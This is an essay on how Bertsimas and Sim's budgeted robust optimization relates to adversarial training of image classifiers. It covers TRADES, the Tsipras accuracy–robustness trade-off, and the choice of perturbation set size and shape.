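Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had shown that robust plans often give up little in objective value. In their 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose how much to give up by setting a budget $\Gamma$, the number of coefficients in a constraint that may be wrong. Soyster's intervals, by contrast, guard against every coefficient being wrong at once. With a budget, the constraint needs a safety margin equal to the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest losses that individual coefficient errors could cause.

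*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, shows how duality turns this into a linear program. The dual has the same form as the one Globerson and Roweis used in 2006 for an opponent who deletes $K$ features, with $\Gamma$ in place of $K$.

The plan also gives protection when more than $\Gamma$ coefficients are wrong. If $n$ coefficients are uncertain, and their errors are independent and symmetrically distributed within their intervals, then

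$$\Pr[\text{the constraint fails}]\;\le\;e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}.$$

With 200 uncertain coefficients, a budget of 43 keeps this probability below 1%. If all the possible losses are equal, the margin is only 21.5% of what full protection needs.

Bertsimas and Sim tried this on a cargo problem with 200 items, each of which might weigh up to 10% more or less than listed. Full protection against overloading lowered the value of the cargo by 5.5%. Allowing up to a 0.57% chance of overloading lowered it by only 1.54%.

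In deep learning, the corresponding loss is in accuracy on unaltered images, which PGD training lowered by about eight percentage points for the wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Yu and colleagues split the error under attack into the share of images that the network misclassifies even without an attack and the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. For the 2017 network under 20-step PGD, these shares were 12.7% and 41.5%.

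TRADES trains on the ordinary loss plus $\beta$ times the largest change in the network's prediction that an attack can cause. Here $\beta$ plays much the same role as $\Gamma$. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 from about 49% to about 57% and lowered clean accuracy from about 89% to about 85%. El Ghaoui was a coauthor, so the team knew robust optimization.

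### Whether more data removes the trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which a robust classifier must lose some accuracy. One feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, in 95% of cases and equals its negative in the rest. Many other features each follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

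With 100 such features and $\eta=0.3$, their average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.6 can switch every mean between $0.3$ and $-0.3$, so that the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

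No classifier can have the best of both. Suppose that one has 99% clean accuracy.

1. In 5% of unaltered cases the first feature is wrong. The classifier can fail on at most a fifth of these, or its total error would exceed 1%. In the other four fifths it trusts the weak features.
2. After an attack on a case whose first feature is right, the weak features all point to the wrong label. The result looks exactly like an unaltered case of the other class whose first feature is wrong.
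3. The classifier therefore gives the wrong label in at least four fifths of such cases. A full calculation, including the cases where the first feature was wrong from the start, limits its robust accuracy to 19%.

This argument concerns the true distribution, so even unlimited data would not help. It also differs from the 2004 result, whose probability bound assumes independent random errors. In robust optimization, protection can never improve the optimal value, because it only removes plans from consideration. But training a classifier does not optimize its accuracy on new images, so robust training can raise that accuracy by acting as a regularizer, as it did in the small-scale tests of 2014 and 2015.

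Photographs may not resemble the constructed problem. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels. Even the closest pair differ by about 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Boxes with the usual radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, around images with different labels therefore never overlap, so some classifier can label all these images correctly under any attack within the boxes. This does not prove the same for every photograph, but it suggests that the accuracy lost in robust training comes at least partly from how networks learn.

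Progress on RobustBench supports this. As researchers added data and enlarged the networks, clean and robust accuracy rose together, and by 2025 a leading robust model was slightly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary wide network of 2017. Robust models still trail the best ordinary networks, which now exceed 99% clean accuracy, but the gap has narrowed.

### How large the perturbation set should be

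The budget $\Gamma$ also provided a way to choose an uncertainty set. A planner chooses an acceptable risk of failure, and the bound gives the size of the set. If only the mean and covariance of the errors are known, the 2010 survey gives a weaker guarantee. For an ellipsoid of radius $\Delta$, the probability of failure is at most $1/(1+\Delta^2)$, so a risk of 1% requires a radius of almost 10.

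Xu and colleagues proposed several ways to set the budget for a classifier. Someone who knows the distribution of the disturbances can simulate them and set the budget to the total they stay below with, say, 95% probability. Someone with only a rough prior belief about the total can use its expected value as the coefficient of the penalty. Someone with only the data can split the training set in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and use the size and direction of the differences to choose both the norm and the budget.

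Researchers settled on fixed perturbation limits for image benchmarks, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. These limits make results easy to compare, but they aren't based on a probability or a measurement. Shaham and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the uncertainty set should depend on the problem, and cited the survey by Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, but their experiments used standard norm balls.

The older rules would not have determined how large a change to allow, because they need an error distribution to compute a probability, and a deliberate attack has none. A more natural limit is the largest change that leaves the correct label intact. By that standard, the labeling test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images.

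For linear regression, Ribeiro and colleagues found a rule that depends on the data. With $n$ examples, $p$ features and no feature value larger than $M$, the radius should be proportional to

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}.$$

Under this rule, the training radius is halved when the number of examples quadruples. The Lasso has a similar rule for its penalty, but using it requires knowing the size of the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training the noise size cancels out, so the radius can be set without it. On genetic data from wheat, a radius chosen roughly this way predicted about as well as a Lasso penalty tuned by cross-validation. The rule is meant for accurate prediction, not for defense. In tests with an attacker, the best training radius was not always equal to the attacker's.

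The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. The MNIST network of 2017 was robust to changes inside its $\ell_\infty$ box but fragile under $\ell_2$ changes. Ribeiro and colleagues analyze the opposite mismatch for linear models. If a model has the smallest $\ell_2$ norm among those that fit the data exactly, their bound on the extra error under an $\ell_\infty$ attack grows with $\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the number of features. For 784 features, this factor is 28.

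Training against several types of perturbation at once helps only partly. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could choose among $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

Other proposals tie the set to the image or to human vision. *MMA Training* (Ding and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed $\varepsilon$ with each image's current distance from the decision boundary, so the radius varies with the image's difficulty. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021) limits changes by a distance designed to match how different two images look to people. Networks trained this way resisted several kinds of attack not used in training. Both proposals follow the 2008 advice to look at how the data vary, but neither has a probability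 guarantee like those of Bertsimas and Sim.

### Forgotten or re-established

Deep learning researchers can fairly say that they did more than repeat old work. A theorem about linear classifiers doesn't establish anything about networks until someone proves or tests a version for networks. The 2008 equality is only an approximation for networks, and researchers needed experiments to find out how often it fails. No one could have derived the 2019 accuracy trade-off from a bound for independent errors in a linear constraint.

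The reply does not apply to every older result. Drucker and Le Cun designed double backpropagation for neural networks, so a lack of convexity did not prevent its use in 2014 or 2015. The exact worst case for linear regression could also have been used unchanged. But double backpropagation, which dates from 1991, penalized sensitivity to small changes and did not search for the worst change in a set of fixed size. Someone who remembered it would have started with a gradient penalty, and would still have had to discover that a network can keep that penalty low without being robust.
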